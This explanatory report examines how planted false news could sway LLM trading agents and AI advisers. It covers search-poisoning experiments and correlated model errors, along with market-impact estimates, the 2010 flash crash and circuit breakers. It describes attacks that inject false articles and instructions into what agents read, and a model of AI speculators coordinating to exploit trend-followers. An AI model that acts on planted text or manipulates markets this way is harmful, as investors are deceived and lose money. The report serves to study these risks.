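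Live tests are slow, and they cannot easily show whether planted text changes an agent's trades or advice. *TraderBench* (2026), a set of tests for trading agents, notes that one live-market benchmark needs 50 days for each round. Planting false news about a real company to see which agents traded on it would also risk deceiving real investors. *TraderBench* itself manipulates the market data that agents receive, not the news.

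### One false search result and an AI adviser

An AI adviser that searches the web, unlike Wang and Saxena's agent, could find a second source before recommending a trade. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested whether models use that opportunity well.

The researchers created four small imitation webs, with 15,476 articles on 77 sites. The articles described invented organisations, laws and events so that models could not answer from memory, and the researchers removed questions that GPT-5 could often answer without searching. They then put 587 questions to each model ten times under two conditions, one with ordinary search results and one with a false article at the top of the first search. All the true articles remained available, and a model could search and read for up to 100 rounds.

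| Model | Correct answers, ordinary search | Correct answers, one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65% | 18% |
| o3 | 48% | 17% |
| o1 | 39% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 4% |

The models searched barely more when they met the false article. GPT-5 averaged 6.5 searches and page visits in the ordinary condition and 6.6 with the false article. In some runs it read several accurate articles and still gave the false answer. The models also remained confident when they were wrong. Shah and Ozgur had warned them that some sources might be fabricated and told them to compare several, so a general warning of this kind is not enough.

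People did far better, scoring 98% with ordinary results and 93% with the false article on 50 questions, using the same search tool. The sample was small and came from one of the four webs, but it shows that the questions were answerable.

The drop from 65% to 18% would probably be smaller for a question about a well-known company's past, because a model's training data already includes a good deal about companies like Apple or Walmart. Breaking news is closer to the invented webs, since today's events can't be in any model's training data. Shah and Ozgur tested only the top position, which a manipulator might find hard to reach on a real search engine. A false article further down the page could have much less effect.

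Web search is dangerous when someone has planted text for a particular search to find, but turning search off would usually make an adviser worse. *Look It Up* (2025) compared models' answers to factual questions with and without search, when no text had been planted. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, searching corrected 295 wrong answers and made 33 right ones wrong.

Dai, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test on investment questions in *When Hallucination Costs Millions*. They gave 17 models 178 cryptocurrency tasks adapted from real users' questions, such as tracing funds or judging a project's security. The best model, GPT-5, got 67% right using search and data tools. Sixteen junior analysts and students averaged 80% on a tenth of the tasks. More than half of the models' tool calls were web searches, even though other tools gave direct access to blockchain records,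 which are much harder to fake.

Dai and colleagues say that the models fell for misleading web pages and social-media manipulation. We can't tell how often this happened from their scores, which compare models with people rather than the same model with and without a false article. The tasks also had answers that a researcher could check, whereas "Should I buy this share?" has no such answer.

To test whether planted text changes an AI adviser's recommendations, a researcher would need to borrow the design of the trading tests, asking about the same share many times, with and without one false article in the search results, and counting how often the recommendation changes. Since users can ignore or check the advice, the researcher would also have to measure how many people acted on it.

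## Estimating how many agents would react the same way

The number of agents that act on a false story depends on how likely each one is to act and on how closely their decisions move together. The most relevant estimate of this correlation comes from seven language models given the same trading scenarios. Their decisions had a correlation of roughly 0.5 (0 means independent, 1 means identical) once their reactions to mispricing were set aside. At that level, the reaction of 1,000 agents is about as unpredictable as that of two independent ones. Agents trading at live prices buy and sell in clusters, but nobody seems to have measured how closely their reactions to one false story match.

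### The average share and the spread around it

Suppose N agents read the same false item and each acts on it with probability p. The share that acts is p on average, whether or not the agents behave alike. Similarity affects how far the share strays from that average. If r is the correlation between any two agents' decisions, the standard deviation of the share (roughly, its typical distance from the average) is

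SD = √( p(1 − p) × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × r] ).

Agents decide independently when r is 0 and all do the same thing when r is 1. With p = 0.5 and r = 0.3, knowing that one agent has acted raises the probability that another acts from 50% to 65%.

If 1,000 agents each have p = 0.5 and react independently, the share moved by a false story has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so nearly every false story moves between 470 and 530 of them. If r is 0.3, the standard deviation is about 27 points, and some stories move very few agents while others move nearly all of them. If the share follows a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, about 8% of false stories would move more than 900 agents, which would practically never happen if the agents were independent.

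Adding more agents barely narrows the spread, because r stays the same as 1/N shrinks. A group of N agents has the same spread as N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. At r = 0.3, a group of a thousand agents has the same spread as about 3.3 independent ones, and so does a group of a million.

Diversity therefore protects a market against correlated failure, in which many agents make the same mistake at once, but it does not reduce the average reaction. If p is 0.9, every false story moves about 900 of 1,000 agents even when they react independently. A manipulator also chooses which story to plant, and the more the number of agents moved varies between stories, the further the most effective stories exceed the average.

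### Shared news, shared models and shared design

Agents can react alike because they read the same news, run on the same or similar models, or have builders who gave them the same prompts, tools and risk rules.

All three kinds of overlap are common in published designs. Wang and Saxena (2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for LLM trading agents in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, which is separate from their study of planted news. Fourteen take news as input, and 12 use the same family of models. The most popular design has more than 100,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub, although stars don't show whether anyone has traded with the design. Wang and Saxena also argue that amateurs' agents use the same few news feeds because free sources are limited.

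The source of the sameness matters because switching models removes only one part of it. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, divide the variation in agents' behaviour into a part that agents on the same model family share (a), a part that all agents share because of their common environment (e), and a part unique to each agent (i). The correlations are then

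- same model family: r = (a + e) / (a + e + i)
- different model families: r = e / (a + e + i).

Suppose that a is 0.2, e is 0.3 and i is 0.5. The correlation is then 0.5 between two agents from the same family and 0.3 between two from different families. With p = 0.5 again, spreading 1,000 agents over many families would cut the standard deviation from 35 points to about 27 at best, because the agents would still share an environment.

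That environment includes more than news. In the market Ross and colleagues simulated, the largest common factor was that every agent began with the same portfolio, so they ran out of cash or shares at similar times.

Shared design can also steer agents whose owners want different things. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied two trading systems their own laboratory had built. In one, customers' agents traded about 100 contracts linked to cryptocurrencies and other assets, mostly with simulated money. The software showed each agent a list of nine contracts: the top three gainers, the top three losers and the three most heavily traded. The agents opened 46.5% of their positions in contracts on the list, compared with the 8.9% expected if they had chosen at random. They picked the third-ranked gainer 1.75 times as often as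 the fourth, which had just missed the list.

This happened with every type of strategy and prompt template. When a broker gives all its customers the same agent, as Robinhood began doing in September, it makes many such choices for them.

### Different models often make the same mistakes

In 2020, before there were LLM trading agents, Gary Gensler, later the SEC's chair, and Lily Bailey argued in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* that firms relying on the same models and data could behave alike. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden warned that AI agents could amplify volatility in a stressed market if they "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers". Whether they would do so depends partly on how different the available models are.

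Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection between the two models.

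Some of this agreement may have little to do with AI, since people taking the same test might also have clustered on the most plausible wrong answer.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports another test, in which models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model chose the right answer on 98% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. An investor who asks several chatbots about a suspicious story and goes with the majority could reject a correct answer in the same way.

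Rating job applicants is closer to giving investment advice, because it calls for judgement. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with a person's. Between pairs of models, deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure is probably too high, because both models are compared with the same human rating, so any oddity in that rating looks like an error they share.

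The estimate of 0.5 for trading comes from Ross and colleagues. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged five answers per scenario and subtracted the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained. The variance of what was left was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 for the average of even a very large group, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.5 between models.

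The estimate is rough. Averaging five answers removes much of the randomness in individual decisions, so two individual agents would probably be less alike than the estimate suggests. What remained also includes sensible reactions that the models shared, such as trading less when prices are volatile.

More capable models resembled one another more, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' result and suggests that the problem could grow as models improve. The statistics overstate the strength of this finding, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs of models, so the pairs are not independent. Sharing a developer made no significant difference, but probably only three pairs shared one, too few to rule out an effect.

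Wang and Saxena's review cites a prediction-market experiment that suggests an even higher correlation. Ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, which implies r ≈ 0.7.

### Three models and five false stories

The main trading experiments did not test how an agent that meant to keep its shares would react to bad news. In the review, Wang and Saxena tested that case on three small, fast models. Each model held 300 shares of a large company and saw a range of recent price movements along with one false story. One story was an invented report of an SEC investigation, and the others closely copied real hoaxes, including a 2022 tweet from an account impersonating the drugmaker Eli Lilly.

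The last column shows the share of agents that would sell if a third of them used each model.

| False story | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet | Under 4% | 99% | 96% | About 65% |
| Pentagon explosion | Under 4% | 99% | 90% | About 63% |
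| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% | 41% |

Mixing models helped only where the models disagreed. A mix of models would have made a third fewer sales after the AP tweet than a market of DeepSeek agents, but it would not have helped with the Emulex release, because every model sold.

The table also shows why r can mislead without p. Across these five stories, the correlation between two copies of Luna is about 0.8, because the copies mostly sold together or held together. For two copies of Gemini it is only about 0.04, because at least 90% of the copies sold on every story, which left almost no variation to correlate. That consistent selling makes Gemini the more dangerous model here, despite its low correlation. Both correlations are very rough because they are based on only five stories.

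Luna held after the AP and Pentagon stories because they lacked confirmation, which it mentioned in nearly all of its replies. Gemini's resistance was less useful because it seems to have come from remembering the 2013 hack, which would not help with a new falsehood. The version of the AP tweet in the table replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President". With the original name, Gemini sold only 28% of the time, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the tweet a hoax.

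Giving the agents different instructions made their reactions less similar and also lowered the average reaction. Wang and Saxena wrote prompts for five kinds of investor, including a day trader, a retiree and a buy-and-hold saver. With these prompts, DeepSeek's rate of selling after the SEC story was 67% instead of 100%, and Luna's was 53% instead of 77%, because the long-term and value investors kept their shares. So diversity can also reduce p, but only if some of the added agents are less likely to react.

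### Reasons to expect more variety

In experiments for the Federal Reserve, Hansen and Lee found that language models herded less than people. In economics, herding usually means copying other traders even when one's own information points the other way, so less of it should mean fewer bubbles that grow through imitation. But the result is little help in predicting how agents would react to planted news, because a thousand agents can all sell on the same headline without copying one another.

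Randomness within a single model is better evidence that agents would react differently. Barton and colleagues replayed 280 market situations three times each and made the models choose a contract to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen models changed theirs in 90% to 95%. These models had many contracts to choose from and no strong headline to react to, so their choices could vary more easily than those of an agent deciding whether to sell a share after a report of fraud.

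Models also differ in portfolio style and in the amount of risk they take, according to *LiveTradeBench* (2025), which tested them on live market data. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), another live test, results depended heavily on each agent's design. Agents that customers build themselves could therefore vary quite a bit, even if most of them use the same model.

Agents' mandates and holdings differ as well. An agent that may buy only index funds will ignore a story about one drugmaker, and an agent that doesn't own the drugmaker's shares can't sell them unless it is allowed to sell short.

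Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in October 2025 that no systemic risk was yet visible from the use of AI agents. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the committee took a similar view on 1 April 2026 but warned that the risk could rise quickly. Both judgements were about how far firms had adopted AI agents, so they do not show that the agents would behave differently from one another. Both also came before Robinhood opened its accounts to customers' agents.

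### Agents trading at live prices

*Agentic Trading*, a May 2026 survey of the field, described simultaneous selling by similar agents as a plausible risk but gave no measurement of it. Two studies have since recorded how large groups of agents behaved at live prices.

The only large record of agents trading real money comes from the other system that Barton and colleagues built. For three weeks in February and March 2026, 3,505 customer accounts traded 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies that usually begin as jokes. The same Qwen model managed every account, although customers could adjust its settings and write their own strategies. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts, or 45%, bought the same coin within one hour. The accounts' holdings also became more alike, with average overlap rising from 0.30 to 0.47 on a scale from 0 (no coins in common) to 1 (the same coins).

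The system also recorded 3,878 "sell cascades", but it counted one whenever at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes, a low threshold for a group that averaged about 100 transactions in that time. Most trading took place in five-minute periods that contained both buying and selling, so even agents on a single model usually disagreed. Some overlap was inevitable with only 12 coins available, and there is no data on people trading the same coins for comparison.

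Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, had a better comparison but used simulated money. They ran 200 agents on four model families for seven trading days in October. In some groups of ten, the agents worked in isolation, while in others they could read each other's messages or notes.

Some agents made the same trade even when isolated. All 50 Claude Opus 5.5 agents bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, whether or not they could communicate. Five of the isolated ones bought at the same price in the same second. By contrast, only two of the ten isolated Grok agents bought TSMC, compared with eight to ten in each Grok group that shared a message board.

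Communication had a clearer effect on selling. In the isolated groups, 14% to 53% of sales came within 30 minutes of another member's sale of the same stock. In the communicating groups, 40% to 91% did, and each of these 16 groups had a higher share than the isolated group using the same model. Fayaz and colleagues found no detectable effect of a new message on trades that same morning, so the agents were probably carrying out plans they had shared on earlier days. Each combination of model and communication method had only one group, so chance events within a group could explain some of the differences.

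One accidental falsehood spread during the experiment. A DeepSeek agent mistook a news item about a March attack for a report of a new one, and noted it as a reason to keep an energy investment. Two other agents in its group of ten took up the claim, one of them within two and a half minutes. A fourth agent checked the story and published a correction seven and a half minutes after the original note. The first agent received the correction the next day, but its notes still described a new attack two days after that.

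This is a single case, and the false claim supported a position the agent already held. But it shows that agents can pass on a falsehood to others that have not read the original story, so counting only the readers of a planted story could underestimate N.

### What simulated markets add

In a simulated market, a researcher can give every agent the same false information without deceiving real investors. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes a simulated market with an order book, dividends, and agents that had different strategies, information and starting wealth. The models consistently followed the strategies in their instructions. This is worrying if most owners copy the same prompt, because their agents could then react the same way to false news. Varied instructions would reduce that risk, but we can't tell from the simulation how varied real owners' instructions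 are, because Lopez-Lira chose the strategies himself.

Ross and colleagues tested shared misinformation directly by mixing LLM agents with traders that bought and sold at random. When the agents had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the share's true value as agents made up more of the market. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that its estimate of that value was 25% to 30% too high. With these comments, the average pricing error in a market of only LLM agents was five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders.

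These comments also included instructions to trade on the lower estimate, so the test combined information injection with prompt injection. Because each simulation used one model for all its agents, the results could not show whether a mix of models would have done better.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is building a simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will compare LLM-based portfolio managers with managers that follow fixed rules. It aims to identify what makes the LLM managers' decisions more or less correlated, including under stress, and to explore ways of changing their behaviour. The announcement on 4 June contained no results. Because the project concerns how managers divide money among investments, its findings may not apply to agents that trade on a headline within seconds.

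### From a share to a number of agents

To estimate a number from these results, a supervisor has to decide which agents to count. Robinhood had more than 150,000 customers with agent accounts in September, but few of those agents would hold shares in any particular small company. If 2% hold the shares and half of those read a false report of fraud before the company denies it, the supervisor would count about 1,500 agents.

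If each of the 1,500 agents sells with probability 0.6, about 900 sell on average. The standard deviation is about 20 agents if they decide independently, 400 if the correlation r between any two agents' decisions is 0.3, and 520 if r is 0.5. Planning for 900 would be reasonable if the agents are independent, but at either of these correlations a supervisor should allow for nearly all 1,500 selling.

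The 2% and the half are guesses. The 0.6 is near the middle of the 46% to 72% range in Wang and Saxena's four-model replay, so it is probably too high for a typical false story, but not for a well-chosen one.

False good news could reach far more agents, because any agent with cash can buy. If half of the 150,000 read the story, N is 75,000 instead of 1,500. That is an upper limit, because many agents look up news only about shares they already own or follow.

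The same calculation is harder for AI advisers. A very large number of investors ask the same few popular chatbots for advice, so r between their recommendations could be high. But investors decide separately whether and when to follow the advice, which makes simultaneous trades less likely. A supervisor can't usefully estimate N or p without knowing how many people ask about a share and then follow the chatbot's advice.

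## Estimating the price move, and whether trading halts would stop it

On an ordinary day, orders from a few thousand AI agents would barely move a large company's share price. A standard formula predicts a move of about 0.15% if 6,000 agents each buy $16,000 of a heavily traded share, and about 0.9% if 600 agents do the same in a share that trades much less. The formula assumes that other traders keep quoting prices. In the flash crash of May 2010, many traders stopped quoting, and US share prices fell by more than 5% in under five minutes without any false news. The US has trading halts for such crashes, but neither the AP tweet of 2013 nor the tariff headline of 2025 moved prices far enough to trigger a market-wide halt.

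### How much money each agent would commit

In a two-month simulation, each false item of good news led Wang and Saxena's agent to buy $16,000 to $17,000 of shares, or about 80% of the $20,000 it could spend. Half of that $20,000 was borrowed. If 600 agents each bought $16,000 of shares in response to the same news, their total purchases (the forced order flow) would be $9.6 million.

The $16,000 applies only to buying, since false bad news mostly makes the affected agents sell what they already hold. The figure is also high for today's small investors, whose agent accounts at Robinhood average roughly $1,700.

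### The square-root rule

Traders often estimate market impact with the square-root rule:

move ≈ Y × σ × √(Q / V).

Q is the value of the orders, and V is the value of the shares that normally trade in a day. σ is the share's daily volatility, its typical percentage move in a day. Y is a constant that most studies put close to 1. Researchers have found roughly this pattern in shares, futures, options and bitcoin, mostly by studying large investors' orders, which brokers split into small pieces and trade over hours or days.

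Under this rule, doubling the move takes four times as many orders. One explanation is that traders place few offers close to the current price and more further away. If the number of offers at each price grows in proportion to its distance from the current price, the total available within a distance m grows with m². Buying a quantity Q then pushes the price up by an amount proportional to √Q.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 agents buy a share that trades $100 million a day and has a daily volatility of 3%. Their $9.6 million of purchases is 9.6% of a day's trading, so the price should rise by 3% × √0.096, or about 0.9%. Now suppose 6,000 of 10,000 agents buy a share that trades $10 billion a day and has a daily volatility of 1.5%. Their $96 million of purchases is less than 1% of a day's trading, so the price should rise by only about 0.15%.

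The table adds a smaller company and accounts of the size that Robinhood's customers have. The volumes and volatilities are illustrative.

| Share | 600 agents with $1,700 | 600 agents with $16,000 | 6,000 agents with $16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small: $10 million a day, volatility 4% | 1.3% | About 4%, very rough | No useful estimate |
| Medium: $100 million a day, volatility 3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | About 3%, very rough |
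| Large: $10 billion a day, volatility 1.5% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.15% |

The rough entries are for orders worth nearly a full day's trading. Most of the evidence for the rule comes from orders below about a tenth of a day's trading, so even the 0.9% figure is close to the limit of that evidence.

When more agents make the same decision, the price move grows proportionally less than the number of orders. If all 1,000 agents bought shares in the medium-sized company, rather than 600 of them, the move would grow only from 0.9% to 1.2%. The choice of company affects the move far more. Even if Robinhood's customers put the entire $250 million in their agent accounts into the large company's shares on one day, the rule predicts a rise of about 0.24%.

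Wang and Saxena roughly estimated that in a thinly traded share, a single agent's order would cost the agent between $5 and $20 by moving the price against it. They then multiplied a middle value of $10 by the number of agents. This gives a plausible total cost for separate orders, but it is a poor guide to how far the price would move. A cost of $10 on a $16,000 order means that the order moved the price by about 0.12%. If impact grew in proportion to the number of orders, 600 of them would move the price by 75%, compared with about 3% under the square-root rule.

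They estimate that somebody trading ahead of the agents could earn the same $10 per agent. With 1,000 agents that is about $10,000, while Mark Jakob made more than $241,000 from the Emulex hoax. At present, a manipulator would probably earn more from the people and older programs that traded on a false story than from the agents.

### When the orders arrive within seconds

The square-root rule estimates the same price move whether the orders arrive over a day or in a minute, because it has no term for time. This is its main weakness when AI agents all read the same headline. The medium-sized share in the table trades about $256,000 in an average minute. If all $9.6 million of orders arrived in one minute, they would equal 37 minutes of normal trading, and other investors would have little time to notice the higher price and offer shares. Wang and Saxena expect impact to grow faster than the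 number of agents once orders cluster within a few seconds, but they did not measure this.

The fall after the AP tweet is a check on the rule. If the daily volatility of the S&P 500 was about 0.8% at the time, then by the rule a fall of 0.95% would have required more than a full day's worth of net selling in just over two minutes, which plainly didn't happen. Most of the fall must have come from traders who cancelled their offers to buy or lowered the prices they would pay, because they thought the report might be true.

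The agents' orders therefore add to the effect of the story itself. A supervisor who calculated a move of 0.9% for a company like Vinci would be estimating only what AI agents might add to a fall of 18%.

### The flash crash of May 2010

The flash crash is the best-documented case of orders moving prices far more than their size would suggest. On 6 May 2010, US markets were already falling because of worries about Greek government debt. At 14:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are the S&P 500 futures that also fell after the AP tweet. The company's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

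Staff of the SEC and the CFTC reconstructed the next few minutes in a joint inquiry. High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts and then began reselling them, largely to one another. This trading raised the volume, which made the fund company's program sell faster, although few new buyers had arrived. Between 14:41 and 14:45 the E-mini fell by more than 5%. Offers to buy it shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning.

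The 75,000 contracts were about 3% of a normal day's volume at the time. With a daily volatility of 1.5%, the square-root rule predicts a fall of less than 0.3%. The actual fall was almost twenty times as large, though other people were also selling.

At 14:45:28 the futures exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling, and a few traded for a penny because the only remaining offers to buy were ones that market makers never expected anyone to accept. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier.

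People still disagree about what caused the flash crash. The futures exchange argued that the fund company's order was too small to explain it. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to spoofing, and US authorities said his false orders had added to the pressure on prices that day. Neither explanation involves planted news, so the crash shows how far prices can fall once a cascade has started, but not how likely a false story is to start one.

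Wang and Saxena argue that agents selling together could create the conditions for such a cascade, because a market maker cannot offset orders that all go in one direction. They think a crash on the scale of 2013 would require a story to reach many agents at once in a market with little liquidity and leave no time for people to step in. They don't know how many agents it would take.

### What makes the move larger or smaller

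A price move can trigger further orders. If each 1% fall causes sales that push the price down by another k%, the total fall is

total = m / (1 − k),

where m is the initial fall. At k = 0.5, a fall of 0.9% becomes 1.8%, and at k = 0.8 it becomes 4.5%. As k approaches 1, the fall continues until buyers arrive or somebody stops trading. Nobody has measured k for a market with many AI agents, and it probably rises as liquidity disappears.

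Stop-loss orders raise k, because agents that buy on the same story at similar prices could easily choose similar stop levels. If a denial pushed the price down to those levels, the 600 agents would sell their $9.6 million of shares into an already falling market.

Borrowing can also force investors to sell when prices fall, but at the level in these experiments, forced selling would add little to most falls. US rules require an investor's own money to make up at least 25% of the value of shares bought with a loan, although brokers can ask for more. An agent with $10,000 of its own money and $16,000 in shares would reach that minimum only after the shares lost half their value. Emulex fell that far, but most companies in the earlier hoaxes did not.

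Hedge funds often borrow much more. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warned that forced sales by heavily indebted investors could amplify price moves in a severe crisis. It cites market intelligence that hedge funds contributed to a recent fall in French government bond prices by cutting positions funded by borrowing. The effects on other markets were limited. If a false story moved prices enough to make such funds sell, the AI agents' own trades might be a small part of the total.

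Trend-following investors, including agents like the one Wang and Saxena tested, also enlarge the price move, and many of them can do so without seeing the false story.

Other traders normally limit the price move. Someone who knows that a company hasn't received a takeover offer can sell to the agents that believe it has, and a public denial makes this much safer. Wang and Saxena argue that agents relying on similar models would be less likely to trade against each other in this way. This could matter if agents managed a large part of the market's money. Today they have access to only a tiny share of the money even at Robinhood, so nearly all the money on the other side of their trades is managed by someone else.

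But trading against a false story is risky before anyone has disproved it. A professional who sells short during a takeover rumour loses money if the rumour turns out to be true. Even after a denial, prices may recover slowly, as United Airlines' shares did in 2008.

### Speculators may follow the trend instead of correcting it

Professionals might also have a reason to push a mistaken price further. *Market bubbles and crashes* (2008) describes a 1990 model by De Long and colleagues in which well-informed speculators receive good news and know that trend-followers will buy after the first rise. The speculators therefore buy more than the news justifies, which attracts more trend-followers and moves the price further from what the share is worth.

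In that model each speculator acts alone. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* adds speculators whose AI systems plan many steps ahead. A few informed speculators trade in the same direction to push the price too high or too low, then reverse their positions together at the expense of trend-following investors. Arbitrageurs, who normally correct mistaken prices, have too little money in the model to stop them. The speculators can coordinate without communicating, because each can learn from prices which pattern of trading is most profitable.

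This work builds on an earlier study by the same economists, in which trading algorithms learned to compete less aggressively with one another and earned more than they would under normal competition (Goldstein 2026, slides for a European Central Bank conference). When prices contained little random noise, the algorithms coordinated through price triggers, with each holding back unless the price suggested that another had traded more aggressively. When prices were noisy, the algorithms stopped using aggressive strategies after unlucky losses and rarely tried them again, which also weakened competition and raised their earnings. In both cases, liquidity fell and prices reflected less information.

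Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) publicized the newer paper in October. The mechanism could make planted news more dangerous, since a false story can start the price move that trend-followers chase. It might also slow the return to the right price if the best-informed traders wait for a larger error before trading against it. But the paper studies a model market with a few informed speculators, and its AI systems learn from trading profits, unlike the LLM agents that read news. There is no evidence yet that such speculators are exploiting LLM agents in real markets.

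Jonathan Hall, the member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee who had seen no systemic risk from AI agents in October 2025, raised similar concerns in November 2026. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. He had already considered how AI traders might make markets brittle and highly correlated in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024).

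Of Hall's concerns, liquidity may matter most for planted news. The examples above assume that conventional market makers keep quoting prices while AI agents buy or sell. If AI systems also did much of the market making and all withdrew after the same headline, the square-root rule would greatly underestimate the price move.

### What current US halts would catch

US share markets have two kinds of circuit breaker. The market-wide version depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close:

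- a 7% fall stops trading for 15 minutes
- a 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes
- a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

The 7% and 13% halts do not apply after 15:25, and none of the three halts applies when prices rise. These thresholds took effect on 8 April 2013, two weeks before the AP tweet. The 0.95% fall on the day of the tweet would have had to be more than seven times as large to trigger the 7% halt.

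The tariff headline of 2025 caused a much larger move, but upwards. A similar rule for rises would not have stopped it either, because the rule measures moves from the previous close. The S&P 500 had been as much as 4.7% below Friday's close before the headline, and its high that morning was only about 3.4% above that close. The index can therefore swing by 7% or more within a few minutes and stay well inside the limits.

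The market-wide rule is better suited to a fall like the 2010 flash crash. At the time, a halt required the Dow to fall by at least 10%. It fell by a little over 9%, so trading in shares continued. The S&P 500 fell by more than 8% from its previous close, which would be enough for a halt under today's 7% threshold.

After the flash crash, regulators introduced single-stock price bands. For most large companies, these prevent trades more than 5% above or below the share's average price over the previous five minutes. The limit is 10% for most smaller companies, and wider limits apply to very cheap shares and, for some shares, near the close. If the price is stuck at a band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

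Because the band is set around a moving average, whether a fall reaches it depends on the fall's speed as well as its size. When a price falls steadily, its five-minute average is roughly what the price was two and a half minutes earlier. A large company's share could therefore lose almost 2% a minute, or nearly 10% in five minutes, without reaching the 5% band or being paused. A sudden drop of more than 5% would reach the band at once.

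By this calculation, the bands would have paused trading in Emulex well before it lost 59%. Vinci's fall averaged more than 2% a minute, so a similar fall in a large US company would probably trigger a pause too. A share that moved in line with the S&P 500 would have stayed inside its bands in both 2013 and 2025. None of the moves in the table above would trigger a pause either, unless the orders arrived so quickly that the square-root rule no longer held.

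Even when a halt takes effect, it may end before anyone denies the story. A five-minute pause would have lasted until the AP's denial in 2013, but not until the White House's in 2025. Traders can't tell from a pause triggered by a price move whether the story is true, so they may resume selling when it ends.

### Market-wide kill switches

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets with AI agents might need additional safeguards. She suggested that the Bank of England's simulations with the BIS and the Bundesbank could explore market-wide tools, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading. She raised this as a research question and did not propose a rule, though Computer Weekly's headline was *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

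The only trigger Breeden named was "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She gave no threshold and did not say who would decide that a model was faulty or whether people could keep trading while the agents stopped.

"Faulty" would be a difficult trigger to use against planted news, because an agent that sells after reading a convincing report of fraud may be doing exactly what its owner asked. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee has since warned, in its November assessment, that autonomous systems could put pressure on liquidity even when each one works as intended. A trigger based on prices or on the volume of agents' orders would not require finding a fault, but a price trigger would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary circuit breaker.

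A switch that stopped only AI agents would leave people free to trade against the error. But an exchange would have to know which orders came from agents. Business Quarter reports that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. The switch would also stop any agents that were buying while the others sold, so it could remove liquidity when sellers needed it.

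Different kinds of trader may also call for different limits. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, simulated three types of trading agent after a pilot with hourly cryptocurrency prices. Agents that followed the crowd caused the most frequent but shortest periods of market stress, while manipulative agents caused the fewest but longest. Zheng concludes that regulators should respond to types of behaviour instead of setting uniform limits on volatility or trading. A five-minute pause might be enough to stop a brief rush of selling, but a persistent manipulator could wait for it to end. The simulated agents learned from rewards and didn't read news, so the result is only suggestive for LLM agents.

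Markus Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026) that people may be unable to understand or predict how AI agents will act. He recommends dividing markets so that a part run by people remains available as a fallback. If planted news disrupted trading among agents, investors could still trade in the human part. The division would probably reduce liquidity in normal times, because each part would have fewer buyers and sellers.

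### Halts can trap sellers and may hasten selling

A halt prevents people from selling when some of them most need cash, perhaps to repay a loan or cover losses in another market that is still open. Investors who expect a halt also have a reason to sell before it begins. If the S&P 500 is down 6% and trading stops at 7%, investors who must sell that day may sell right away, and their sales can trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

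China's experience in January 2016 is the usual example. A new rule stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, prices fell 5% within about 15 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed, they reached the 7% limit within roughly two minutes. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, its fourth day in force. Shares were also falling for other reasons, including a weaker currency, so the rule may not have caused all of the rush to sell. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, which probably made the rush worse.

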